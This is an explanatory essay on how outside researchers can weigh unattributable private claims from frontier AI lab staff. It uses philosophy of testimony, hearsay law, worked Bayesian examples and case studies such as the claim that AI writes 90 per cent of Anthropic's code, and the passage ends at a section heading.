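# Building research on private, uncitable claims from frontier AI lab staff

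## What a private, uncitable claim from a lab is

A private claim is a statement about a frontier lab that an insider shares on the condition that the listener not name the speaker or publish the evidence. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Insiders are the lab's current and former employees and contractors, and anyone else to whom it gives confidential access. Researchers elsewhere hear private claims at conferences, in group chats and over meals, and some plan experiments or write papers that depend on them. Readers of a scientific paper expect its author to show where each premise came from, which an author who relies on a private claim cannot do.

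In an invented example, a university researcher named Ruth plans to remove every story about deceitful machines from a language model's training text and then measure whether the model deceives people less. She has a small grant and four months. At a conference dinner, a friend who works at a frontier lab tells her that his lab tried this last year, that it "didn't do much", and that people moved on. He asks her not to name him or the lab.

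Ruth could drop the project and save four months. She could go ahead anyway, reasoning that a failure she can publish is more useful to others than one nobody may mention. Or she could put the remark in a paper as her reason for trying a different method. The right choice depends on details her friend left out. "Didn't do much" might mean that the lab found no change in deception, or a change too small to justify the filtering. The lab may have tried one small model or several large ones. People may have moved on because the method failed, or because the one engineer who cared about it changed teams.

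### Four questions

We can describe a claim by asking whether the listener knows who is speaking, whether the reader can know, whether the speaker observed the fact, and whether anyone could check it. Ruth knew who was speaking but her readers could not, which is typical of a private claim. She forgot to ask whether her friend had observed the fact. Her friend's colleagues could look up the results, but she could not.

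Writers can easily skip the third question, even in published work. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the safety research group Redwood Research, Buck writes that OpenAI was at first secretive about a new way of training models to reason. He adds that he hears the company wrongly assumed its competitors already knew. This second claim is hearsay, a claim passed on by someone who did not observe the fact. Buck flags it with "I hear", but his reader cannot tell whether his informant sat in the relevant meetings or heard the story at another lab.

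The same four questions separate private claims from other kinds of evidence about labs.

| | Does the listener know who is speaking? | Can the reader know? | Did the speaker observe the fact? | Could anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private claim | Yes | No | Often unclear | Rarely at the time |
| Leaked document | Sometimes | Readers see the text, seldom the leaker | Its writer often did | Yes, against other records |
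| Anonymous press source | The reporter does, and sometimes an editor | No, beyond a description | The reporter can ask | The newsroom, in part |
| On-record statement | Yes | Yes | Often clear from the speaker's job | Sometimes |
| Outsider's inference from behaviour | Yes, it is the researcher | Yes | No, only the model's behaviour | Yes, with access to the model |

The closest comparison is an anonymous press source. In Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026), people who spoke on condition of anonymity said that some staff at Elon Musk's company xAI were coding with Anthropic's Claude instead of their own Grok. Readers of that story aren't told who the sources are, just as readers of Ruth's paper wouldn't be. But newsrooms follow a different procedure. The news agency AP allows anonymous material only if it is vital to the report and is information,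 not opinion or speculation. Its reporters must describe the source as specifically as they can and, where relevant, give the source's motive. RTDNA's *Using Confidential Sources*, guidance for broadcast journalists, suggests that newsrooms require reporters to tell their managers who the source is before a story airs. That gives a second person the chance to object, a check that Ruth doesn't have.

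Journalists are also supposed to settle the terms first. Under AP's definitions, "off the record" information cannot be published, while "background" information can be published on negotiated conditions, usually with a description of the source's position. Nobody negotiates terms over dinner, so Ruth does not know whether her friend's request leaves her free to write "an employee of a frontier lab told us".

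An on-record statement, made publicly under a person's or company's name, may be no easier to verify than a private one. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports that Musk told an investment conference Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4. Outsiders cannot count them, but everyone knows the figure is Musk's and can hold it against him later. Ordinary staff have more to lose by speaking under their own names, as OpenAI showed in October 2026 when it fired three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information.

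Inference from behaviour has the opposite strengths, since anyone can repeat the work but the researcher never sees inside the lab. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated the size of closed models by asking them 1,400 factual questions of rising obscurity. A model cannot work out by reasoning a fact such as the year an obscure museum opened, so it has to store it, and each parameter holds roughly 2 to 4 bits of fact. Li fitted the relation between score and size on 93 models whose size is public, then used it to estimate the sizes of the closed ones. The estimates are coarse, with a 90 per cent band of about threefold in either direction, and a model that refuses many questions looks smaller than it is. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, obtained cautious lower bounds from how well models continue fragments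 of well-known texts. Ruth can also use methods like these to roughly test some private claims. If someone tells her a model has ten times the parameters that Li's estimate suggests, she has a reason to doubt it, but these methods will not settle whether the true figure is one trillion or two.

In practice, people mix these kinds of sources. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on a former OpenAI employee's signed essay, a *Financial Times* report based partly on former Google DeepMind researchers, and the author's conversations with unnamed current and former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The author is confident that labs keep some safety research internal but much less sure why, which seems reasonable given those sources.

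### Terms for how labs build models and how researchers publish

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how developers make a model in a series of stages. Pretraining is the first stage of training and takes the most computing power. Developers feed the model an immense amount of text and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Ruth's filter would act at this stage, and she can afford to pretrain only a small model, so the size of the lab's experiment matters a great deal to her.

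Training adjusts the model's parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. People use the number of parameters, called the parameter count, as shorthand for a model's size. Li's open models ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

After pretraining, developers train the model further to shape how it behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on chosen examples, often questions paired with good answers, and it learns to produce similar answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's own answers, and training rewards the kinds they prefer. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which method a lab used. For example, many researchers wrongly believed that OpenAI had used RLHF to produce text-davinci-002.

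A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. Safety researchers read it for signs of what the model is doing. How much they can trust it depends partly on whether training put pressure on that text. Buck says he wishes he knew whether this happened with the leading models.

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability without its developer repeating the teacher's training, so a good open model is weak evidence that its developer has matched a frontier lab's methods.

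A preprint is a paper that its authors post online without waiting for a journal or conference to accept it. Acceptance normally follows peer review, in which editors or conference organisers send the manuscript to other researchers, who judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions and advise for or against publication. Reviewers work mainly from what the authors show them and seldom rerun the experiments.

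### What insiders talk about, and what could later be checked

Some private claims concern facts about a particular model, such as its size, when its training finished, or whether two products use the same underlying network. These claims are the most likely to be checkable later. If a lab releases a model's parameters, anyone can count them, and until then estimates like Li's put loose bounds on the number. Dates also tend to become public. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, by Buck's account, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. The public could eventually check private claims made about either at the time.

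Training practices are harder for outsiders to check. A finished model may show only faint traces of whether the lab filtered its data, distilled from a competitor or let its graders read the chain of thought, so outsiders usually have to wait for the lab to publish that information. Sometimes another lab publishes it first. According to Buck, people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more data, before Google DeepMind published them.

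The remark Ruth heard at dinner is about an unpublished result, and such results are often negative. Buck's example is the finding that scaling up reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not by itself bring massive gains in ability, which he thinks OpenAI's staff knew well before outsiders did. Anyone can run such an experiment again, but that tests the method and gives little evidence about what happened at the lab. If Ruth filters her data and sees no effect, she has a result to publish and modest support for her friend's claim. If she sees a large effect, he may still have told her the truth, because the lab may have used a larger model, a leakier filter or a different measure of deception.

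A claim about a lab's plans can later be compared with what the lab did, but a missed date does not show that the speaker was wrong about the plan. Musk also said that Grok 5 would launch in early 2026. That schedule evidently slipped, since Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July 2026 that his company was releasing Grok 4.5 as its new model. Labs change their plans, so an insider who accurately describes a plan in March can look like a bad source by June.

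The remaining claims are about staff opinion, such as how worried people are, whether they trust the leadership, and which research they think is hopeless. Outsiders could at most verify that staff hold these opinions, and a survey would do that better than a conversation over dinner. Some insiders Buck knows had moderately changed their views on the risk of misaligned AI because of what they learned inside, while others told him the confidential information made no great difference. An outsider who had met only one of these groups would have misjudged the views of the staff as a whole.

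### Why outsiders depend on private claims

The simplest reason is that labs publish little about how they make their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a developer either discloses adequately or does not. The mean score was 40.69. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. The average company satisfied 9.2 of the 34 indicators on what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and training methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each satisfied at most three of these.

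The table gives the percentage of indicators that selected companies satisfied in six areas, for the flagship models of mid-2025.

| Area | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI | IBM | Mean of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 25 | 33 | 8 | 0 | 100 | 31 |
| Size and make-up of the data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 15 |
| Computing power, energy and water | 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 100 | 26 |
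| Information about the model itself | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 38 |
| Safety measures added after pretraining | 80 | 40 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 37 |
| Acceptable use policy | 100 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 69 |

The mean score in 2024 was 58, but the drop overstates the change, because Wan and colleagues tightened the criteria and kept only nine indicators unchanged. Companies did become less open in some ways. AI21 Labs published the amount of computation used to train its model in 2024 but withheld it in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before. Wan and colleagues take the wide spread of scores as a sign that secrecy is largely a company's own choice. IBM's example gives that view limited support, because IBM estimates that the Granite model it described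 cost about 10 million dollars to build, and a lab that spends far more has more to protect.

There is little sign that labs have become more open since. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (December 2026), Ritchie was still asking the leading companies to publish the training compute of each model. Releasing a model's parameters does not make up for the missing information either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the full recipe for its training data.

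None of the Index's hundred indicators covers methods that a developer tried and abandoned, so even a perfect score would not have told Ruth what she wanted to know. Labs can have ordinary reasons for not publishing such methods. *On closed-door AI safety research* attributes most unpublished safety work to the time it takes to write up and to results that seem too incremental to be worth the effort, though it also cites the *Financial Times* on a six-month embargo at Google DeepMind for "strategic" papers on generative AI. A former OpenAI employee told the post's author that breakthroughs "diffuse around informally". The author notes that outside teams must guess what the labs are doing.

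People disagree about how much outsiders miss. Buck estimates that a job at a frontier lab, purely as a source of information useful for safety, is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He thinks the most important thing insiders understand better is how labs train current models to behave well. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. One commenter on Buck's post said that labs already write fairly openly about character training. Another had the impression that labs have kept many trade secrets from the public and that far more information passes between labs than reaches outsiders, but could not reconcile this with how closely open models trail closed ones.

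Buck's figure of 2.5 months is also what he would gain on top of unusually good access to inside information. He talks to lab staff all the time, hears gossip about one company from friends at another, and occasionally receives what looks like a leak of important proprietary information. The gap is presumably wider for a researcher with no friends at a lab, and a single remark over dinner may be the only inside information she gets all year.

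## How much a private report should change a listener's mind

Before the dinner, Ruth would have said there was about a 30 per cent chance that her filter makes no difference to deception. Then her friend told her that his lab had tried it and it "didn't do much". She should now think failure more likely, but how much more depends on how much she trusts someone whose evidence she cannot see. Philosophers call what people tell one another testimony, and have argued since the eighteenth century about what justifies believing it.

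### Whether a speaker has to earn trust

In *Of Miracles*, David Hume argued that our only reason to trust testimony is our experience that reports usually match the facts. He thought our trust in a particular kind of report should therefore depend on how often such reports have turned out to be true. He said listeners should be suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few in number or have a stake in what they claim. He also thought a report is weaker evidence when it describes something unusual, because the listener must then weigh her experience of the world against her experience of witnesses.

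By this standard Ruth has some evidence, because she can recall what her friend told her in the past and whether it was true. Her readers know him only as an employee of a frontier lab, so they would need to know how often such people are right when they speak privately. Hume adds that people tell the truth partly because they are ashamed to be caught in a falsehood. Ruth's friend would be embarrassed in front of her if he turned out to be wrong, but her readers cannot embarrass him because they don't know who he is.

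Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, by contrast, held in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense* (1764, critical edition 1997) that people naturally tend to speak the truth and to believe what others tell them, and that experience then teaches them whom to doubt. C. A. J. Coady defended a similar view in 1992. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, summarises the usual argument for it, which is that nobody has personally checked enough reports to establish that reports are generally reliable, so if we needed that evidence first, we could hardly believe anyone. Goldman isn't sure the argument works. A small child hears adults talk mostly about things in front of them, such as a cat or a toy, and can see the adults looking at those things. This may be decent evidence that people tend to know what they are talking about.

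Default trust would let Ruth's readers believe the unnamed employee unless they had a reason not to, but it takes little to overturn that default. In one of Goldman's examples, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You may believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Ruth could have made a similar check by asking her friend whether he had seen the results himself. Her readers cannot ask, and they already have grounds for doubt, since lab staff have interests of their own and the remark comes to them secondhand. Ruth knows a good deal about her friend, so it matters little whether she starts from Hume's view or Reid's. Her readers' initial trust would depend heavily on which view they started from, but they would probably end up with similar levels of trust either way.

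### Scientists already take each other's word

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, showed that research constantly rests on other people's word, though a strict scientist might say it should not. He described a physics paper with 99 authors on short-lived "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Each had good reasons to believe that somebody else had good reasons. Hardwig also counted most footnotes as appeals to authority, because an author who cites a result has rarely repeated the experiment.

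Hardwig returned to the subject in a 1991 paper. Rolin, in *Trust in Science*, cites it for the point that much scientific knowledge requires teamwork, because one scientist would need too much time or money to gather the evidence. Hardwig also called the trust involved "at least partially blind". Goldman thinks this understates what a listener can learn, since someone who cannot follow an expert's reasons may still have good evidence that the expert has them.

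So it is normal for Ruth to believe a colleague about an experiment she did not run, but she knows unusually little about where the belief came from. Hardwig requires a chain of authority to end with somebody who holds the evidence, and Ruth cannot say whether her friend is that person. Hardwig also says that people who cannot find out who the experts are cannot rationally defer to them, and Ruth's readers are close to that position. They can defer to Ruth, who has deferred to her friend. Hardwig allows longer chains of this kind, but the readers' belief is then only as reliable as Ruth's vetting.

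Hardwig observes that a speaker's bias matters less among equals, because they can test his arguments and will detect the bias. A physicist who skewed the particle data would have had dozens of co-authors who could notice. Colleagues inside the lab could catch Ruth's friend in the same way, but Ruth and her readers could not.

### What a listener can learn about the speaker

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts who disagree: their arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of them, their interests, and their track records. Ruth is only partly a novice. She may understand data filtering as well as her friend does, but she doesn't know what happened at his lab.

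Ruth can start by asking her friend for his argument. If she suggests that the filter may have missed stories in other languages, and he explains at once how the team checked for that, he was probably close to the work. Goldman thinks it reasonable to treat such answers as a sign of expertise, though he warns that practised speakers can sound better informed than they are. Ruth could also ask someone else at the lab whether her friend was in a position to know. Her readers can't question him or his colleagues, and if a paper quotes only "didn't do much", they have no argument to judge.

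Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. That difference could arise without any of the researchers lying. An insider may own shares in the lab or resent the manager who ran the project, and Ruth might know which. Her readers don't know which lab it was, so they cannot guess which way his interests would bias him.

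Goldman suspects that an expert's past record is the best evidence. A novice can score some of an expert's past answers, because many claims that only experts can judge at first become easy for anyone to judge later. In 2000 an ordinary person could not say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody standing there on the day will know. Release dates and parameter counts often become public in the same way. If Ruth writes down what her friend tells her and when, she will have a small record of his accuracy in a year or two. That record would only cover launches, though, and someone who reads every company announcement may still know nothing about a failed pretraining experiment.

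### Four ways the remark could mislead

Lawyers have long dealt with statements from people who are not there to answer questions, and they use "hearsay" for more than second-hand claims. In an American federal court, it covers any statement made outside the current hearing that someone offers to prove what it asserts. If Ruth repeated her friend's remark there to prove that the filter had failed, the remark would be hearsay even if he had run the experiment himself.

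The advisory committee's notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013) say that a witness's value depends on perception, memory and narration, with sincerity sometimes added as a fourth factor. Temple Law's *Hearsay* presents a similar scheme by the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, who names ambiguity instead of narration. All four dangers are easy to imagine at a lab:

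- **Perception.** Ruth's friend saw one flat line on a chart at a team meeting. He did not know that a bug had let half the stories through the filter.
- **Memory.** A year has passed, and he has mixed up this experiment with another one that removed violent text.
- **Ambiguity.** An insider says "we don't train on the chain of thought". He may mean that training put no pressure on that text at all, or only that no grader scored it directly.
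- **Sincerity.** Her friend's team is about to publish on data filtering, and he would be glad if Ruth worked on something else.

Courts try to limit these dangers by having witnesses speak under oath, in person and subject to cross-examination. Ruth spoke to her friend in person and could have cross-examined him, but her readers have none of the three protections. Even so, the committee thought that "only clear folly" would lead a court to refuse all imperfect evidence when the alternative was none. It kept the general rule against hearsay, with exceptions for statements made in circumstances that suggest they can be trusted. It rejected a proposal to let judges weigh each item on its merits, partly because lawyers would find the rulings harder to predict. A researcher doesn't have to make predictable rulings and can weigh each remark separately.

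### The arithmetic of one report

Suppose Ruth initially assigns a probability of 0.30 to X, the claim that the filter made no measurable difference in the lab's experiment. Her friend would tell her X with probability 0.8 if X is true and 0.2 if X is false, and would otherwise tell her the opposite. These figures are only illustrative, since the accuracy of staff reports about their own lab would have to be measured. Her friend is then 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as likely to report X if it is true as if it is false. This number is called the likelihood ratio.

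At 30 out of 100 such dinners, the filter would have failed, and her friend would say so at 24 of them. At the other 70 it would have worked, but he would wrongly say it had failed at 14 of them. Ruth would therefore hear X at 38 dinners, and X would be true at 24 of those, so her belief in X should rise to 24/38, or about 0.63. Hume recommended a similar weighing, in which the listener asks whether it is more likely that the event happened or that the speaker is lying or has been deceived.

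A listener needs stronger evidence to believe a claim that seemed unlikely beforehand. If Ruth had started at 0.05, her friend's remark would have raised her belief only to 0.17. The report's value also depends on what he would have said if X were false. Suppose he is a cynic who says that every project failed. He would report a failure whether or not there was one, so his likelihood ratio would be 1 and Ruth would learn nothing from his report.

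For more complicated cases it is easier to use odds, which are the probability that X is true divided by the probability that it is false. Ruth's odds start at 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 1.71, which is again a probability of 0.63. The table applies the same step to other ways X might reach her.

| How Ruth hears X | Probability if X is true | Probability if X is false | Likelihood ratio | Ruth's belief afterwards |
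|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one insider | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.63 |
| From three independent insiders | 0.512 | 0.008 | 64 | 0.96 |
| From three people who all repeat one colleague | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.63 |
| After one unreliable retelling | 0.68 | 0.32 | 2.1 | 0.48 |
| After two unreliable retellings | 0.608 | 0.392 | 1.6 | 0.40 |

### Three people who heard it from one

If three insiders each learned about the experiment separately, their reports would multiply Ruth's odds by 4 three times, leaving her nearly certain. If all three are repeating one colleague, their reports have a common source, meaning they seem independent but come from one person. Together they would then raise her odds no more than hearing from that colleague directly. Ruth might not be able to tell the two situations apart, since in both she hears the same thing from three people in one week.

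Goldman proves the point for what he calls a "non-discriminating reflector", a person who is just as likely to repeat a claim when it is false as when it is true. The probability that both people assert X is the probability that the original speaker asserts it, multiplied by the probability that the second person then repeats it. The probability of repetition is the same whether X is true or false, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. Even someone who passes on only 40 per cent of what he hears adds no evidence if he does so without regard to its truth.

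David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general, and that its failure matters for how we think about rumours. Repetition can be evidence when people are choosy about what they repeat. Suppose an engineer questions the original speaker before passing his story on, so that she repeats it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false. Her repetition multiplies the odds by a further 1.5, which raises Ruth's belief from 0.63 to 0.72. Goldman allows for this case, since he counts a second opinion as partly independent if its holder has looked for flaws in the speaker's reasons. Ruth can find out which kind of repetition she is hearing by asking each person how they know.

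People also garble what they pass on. A remark that the filter "didn't hurt the model" can become a claim that it "didn't do anything". Suppose each retelling reverses the claim with probability 0.2. If X is true, Ruth hears X when the insider said it and the messenger kept it intact (0.8 × 0.8), or when the insider said the opposite and the messenger reversed it (0.2 × 0.2), for a total probability of 0.68. If X is false, a similar calculation gives 0.32. Hearing X after one retelling therefore raises Ruth's probability of X from 0.30 to 0.48, instead of the 0.63 she would reach by hearing it directly from the insider. After two retellings, it rises only to 0.40. After many, it stays near 0.30, however reliable the original witness was.

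### When nobody objects

Suppose Ruth presents X on a slide during a talk. She can see twenty people from the lab in the audience, and none of them corrects her. Suppose also that each would have spoken up with probability 0.1 if X were false, and would have had nothing to correct if it were true. Should their silence persuade her that X is true?

If each of the twenty audience members decides independently, the probability that all of them stay quiet about a false claim is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.12, or about 8, which raises Ruth's belief from 0.30 to 0.78. On these assumptions, the audience's silence is stronger evidence than her friend's explicit statement.

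The assumption that the employees decide independently is weak, because all twenty work under the same confidentiality rule. Suppose that, if X is false, there is a 0.9 chance that the rule keeps them all quiet and a 0.1 chance that they are all free to speak and do so. Each person's chance of speaking is still 0.1, but the likelihood ratio falls to 1/0.9, or about 1.1, whether the audience includes twenty employees or two hundred. Ruth's belief barely moves, to 0.32.

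Courts face the same problem when one side treats a person's silence as agreement. According to the committee's notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office edition, this inference assumes the person would probably have protested if the statement were untrue. The notes call the inference "a fairly weak one" in criminal cases, where a lawyer may have advised the accused to say nothing. Lab staff often have similar reasons to keep quiet, and misread silence seems to have helped the false belief about text-davinci-002 survive.

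Ruth could learn more from the silence if she had seen the same people correct other mistakes about their lab, since that would suggest the rule leaves them some freedom to speak. Otherwise, people outside the lab may go on believing a story long after everyone inside has stopped. Hume described something similar in the false prophet Alexander, who began among people he thought he could easily fool. Hume wrote that a story everyone rejects where it started could "pass for certain at a thousand miles distance".

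### Which stories reach the dinner table

So far Ruth has assumed her friend would have reported either result. But people prefer to pass on surprising news. Hume's example is gossip about marriages in country towns, where the whole neighbourhood pairs off any two young people of equal rank who meet twice. He thought people spread such reports because they enjoyed being first with the news, and that sensible people ignored them until they had better evidence. At a lab, the failure of a popular idea probably makes a better story than a filter that worked about as well as expected.

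This preference does no harm if only one person could have told Ruth and he is equally keen to pass on a surprising claim whether or not it is true. His keenness then raises both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 4. It becomes a problem when many people could have told her. Suppose five insiders have each formed their own impression of the experiment, with the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 as before. Those who think the filter failed tell the story, and those who think it worked say nothing. Ruth knows only that she has heard the story.

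If X is true, at least one of the five insiders will almost certainly report it. If X is false, the probability that at least one reports it anyway is 0.67. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.5, and Ruth should move from 0.30 to 0.39. With twenty insiders she would stay at 0.30, because someone in a group that size nearly always has the wrong impression. Before she updates much on an exciting story, she should consider how many people could have brought it to her, and whether any of them would have mentioned a dull result.

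### The step from Ruth to her reader

Ruth's readers know less about her source than she does. Suppose she writes that "an employee of a frontier lab" told her X. A reader who also starts at 0.30 might think the employee is equally likely to be as reliable as Ruth's friend or to be guessing, in which case he would say X half the time whether or not it was true. Averaging the two cases gives a probability of 0.65 that he would say X if it were true and 0.35 if it were false, so the reader's belief rises only to 0.44.

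The reader also has to trust Ruth. She may have misheard her friend, or she may need X so badly for her argument that she would have heard it in almost anything he said. If the reader allows a 0.1 chance that Ruth would have written X regardless of what he said, the reader's belief in X falls a little further, to 0.41. Most of the loss in this example comes from not knowing who her friend is. If Ruth could truthfully say enough about his role to convince the reader that he was as reliable as she thinks, the reader's belief would be 0.56, even with the same doubts about her.

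Ruth's choice of which reports to mention matters more. If another equally reliable insider had told her that the filter worked, the two reports would cancel and she should return to 0.30. A reader who sees only the report she mentioned can't make that correction.

### What these numbers leave out

The calculations treat X as either true or false, although her friend's "didn't do much" was vaguer. They also assume that he says either that X is true or that it is false, but insiders often hint, change the subject or say they can't discuss it.

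Speakers who never discussed the experiment with each other may still rely on the same bad evidence. If three engineers all read the same faulty dashboard, the figure of 0.96 is much too high. Reliability also varies by subject, so the numbers that suit a remark about filtering may be wrong for a remark about next year's release.

The inputs are guesses, and small changes to them matter. If Ruth's friend asserts X with probability 0.7 when it is true and 0.3 when it is false, Ruth ends at 0.50. With 0.9 and 0.1, she ends at 0.79. She could easily persuade herself of any of these figures, so she would do better to work with a range and see whether her decision changes within it.

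She also can't decide whether to drop the project from a belief of 0.63 in X alone, because X is about the lab's experiment and hers would probably use a much smaller model.

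## How accurate staff are about their own lab

Ruth gave her friend a likelihood ratio of 4, but the right figure depends on how he knows what he tells her. He may describe something he did or saw, such as a flat line on a chart, or repeat what a colleague told him. He may also estimate a quantity for the whole company that few employees can see, such as how much of its code AI writes.

Company-wide estimates are the easiest to check, because labs sometimes publish their own figures later. The claim that AI writes 90 per cent of Anthropic's code is a well-documented example.

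### The 90 per cent claim

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 per cent of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied "on many teams", but not uniformly. Journalists mostly reported the "absolutely true" answer.

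Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, collected these statements later that month in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and concluded that the prediction had probably not come true. He thought AI wrote around 90 per cent of the code on a minority of teams, but only about 50 per cent of merged lines across the company. Merged lines are those that engineers add to a codebase that colleagues use or the company might deploy.

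Three of Greenblatt's five listed sources are Amodei's public remarks. The fourth is an Anthropic employee who said at The Curve, an AI conference, that AI wrote 90 per cent of the company's code, a claim Greenblatt now considers "straightforwardly false". The fifth is "other private discussion(s)" with Anthropic employees. None of the first four points to a figure near 50 per cent, so that estimate presumably rests on the private discussions. Readers cannot tell how many discussions there were, or whether those employees had seen company statistics or were generalising from their own teams. The basis for the claim at The Curve is also unclear, and that employee may have been repeating Amodei.

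Greenblatt used private claims to overrule both a chief executive speaking on the record and another member of staff. He may well have been right to, but a reader in October 2025 could not check his 50 per cent figure.

### What counts as code

Greenblatt also thought that the share would be closer to 90 per cent than to 50 if he counted all useful code, including scripts run once and thrown away. Both figures could be true. Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines in a week, half of them written by Claude, and Claude also writes 4,000 lines of throwaway scripts. Claude then wrote 50 per cent of the merged code but 90 per cent of all the code (4,500 of 5,000 lines). Without Claude, the engineers might never have written most of those scripts.

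A high share of AI-written code need not mean a large gain in productivity. Greenblatt guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code. One reader of his post would have been surprised by anything less than a fourfold gain, because Anthropic would presumably keep its standards for merged code.

In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, wrote that Claude had written all of his code for more than two months, and "pretty much 100%" of the code across the rest of the company. Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that a company spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70 to 90 per cent. Nolan gives about 90 per cent for Claude Code itself, so even Cherny's product was below his company-wide figure.

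Cherny was much better placed to describe his own work. He knew that he had submitted 22 sets of changes one day and 27 the day before, and that he had typed none of them. His company-wide figure looks like an extrapolation from people who work as he does.

Anthropic's other figures come from its product announcement *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*; a podcast interview with its finance chief, Krishna Rao, which TechSpot reported; and *When AI builds itself*, its June 2026 account of how AI is speeding up its research. The figures differ partly because they count different things.

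| Where the figure appears | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Product announcement | 70–90% | Code written "with Claude Code assistance" |
| Rao's interview | "90%-plus" | Anthropic's code, without a definition |
| *When AI builds itself*, main text | More than 80% in May 2026 | Merged lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude |
| *When AI builds itself*, footnote on its leaders' estimates | 90% or more | Scripts and experimental code as well |

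The distinction in the footnote is much the same as the one Greenblatt drew eight months earlier. Anthropic calls its figure conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's work and because the lines not attributed to Claude include code that other software generated automatically. Anthropic gives no share for October 2025, so its figures don't show whether Greenblatt's 50 per cent was right. But his forecast looks good, because he expected the prediction to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, and the figure of more than 80 per cent dates from month 14.

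By September 2026 Anthropic was also saying that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). An insider who tells Ruth that "Claude does most of the work now" could mean code, which would be roughly true, or research, which would be false.

### People misjudge their own speed

Cherny could reliably say who typed his code. People have more trouble saying how much faster AI makes them, because they have to compare how long the work took with how long it would have taken without AI.

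The best-known evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who were not lab staff. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI use on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), but the developers believed that AI had saved them about a fifth of their time. According to a comment quoted on Willison's weblog, expert forecasters also predicted the effect badly, even when METR told them how experienced the developers were.

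The slowdown is now out of date because coding tools have improved so much. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18 per cent less time with AI and the new ones 4 per cent less, though both confidence intervals included no change. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true gains were probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

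METR has said less about whether people have become better at judging their own gains. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about both speed and the value of their work, since AI may help people do many unimportant things quickly. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

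METR's own employees reported the smallest gains from AI of any group. METR leans towards thinking this is because they knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it, but they may do work that AI helps with less. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

### When labs survey their own staff

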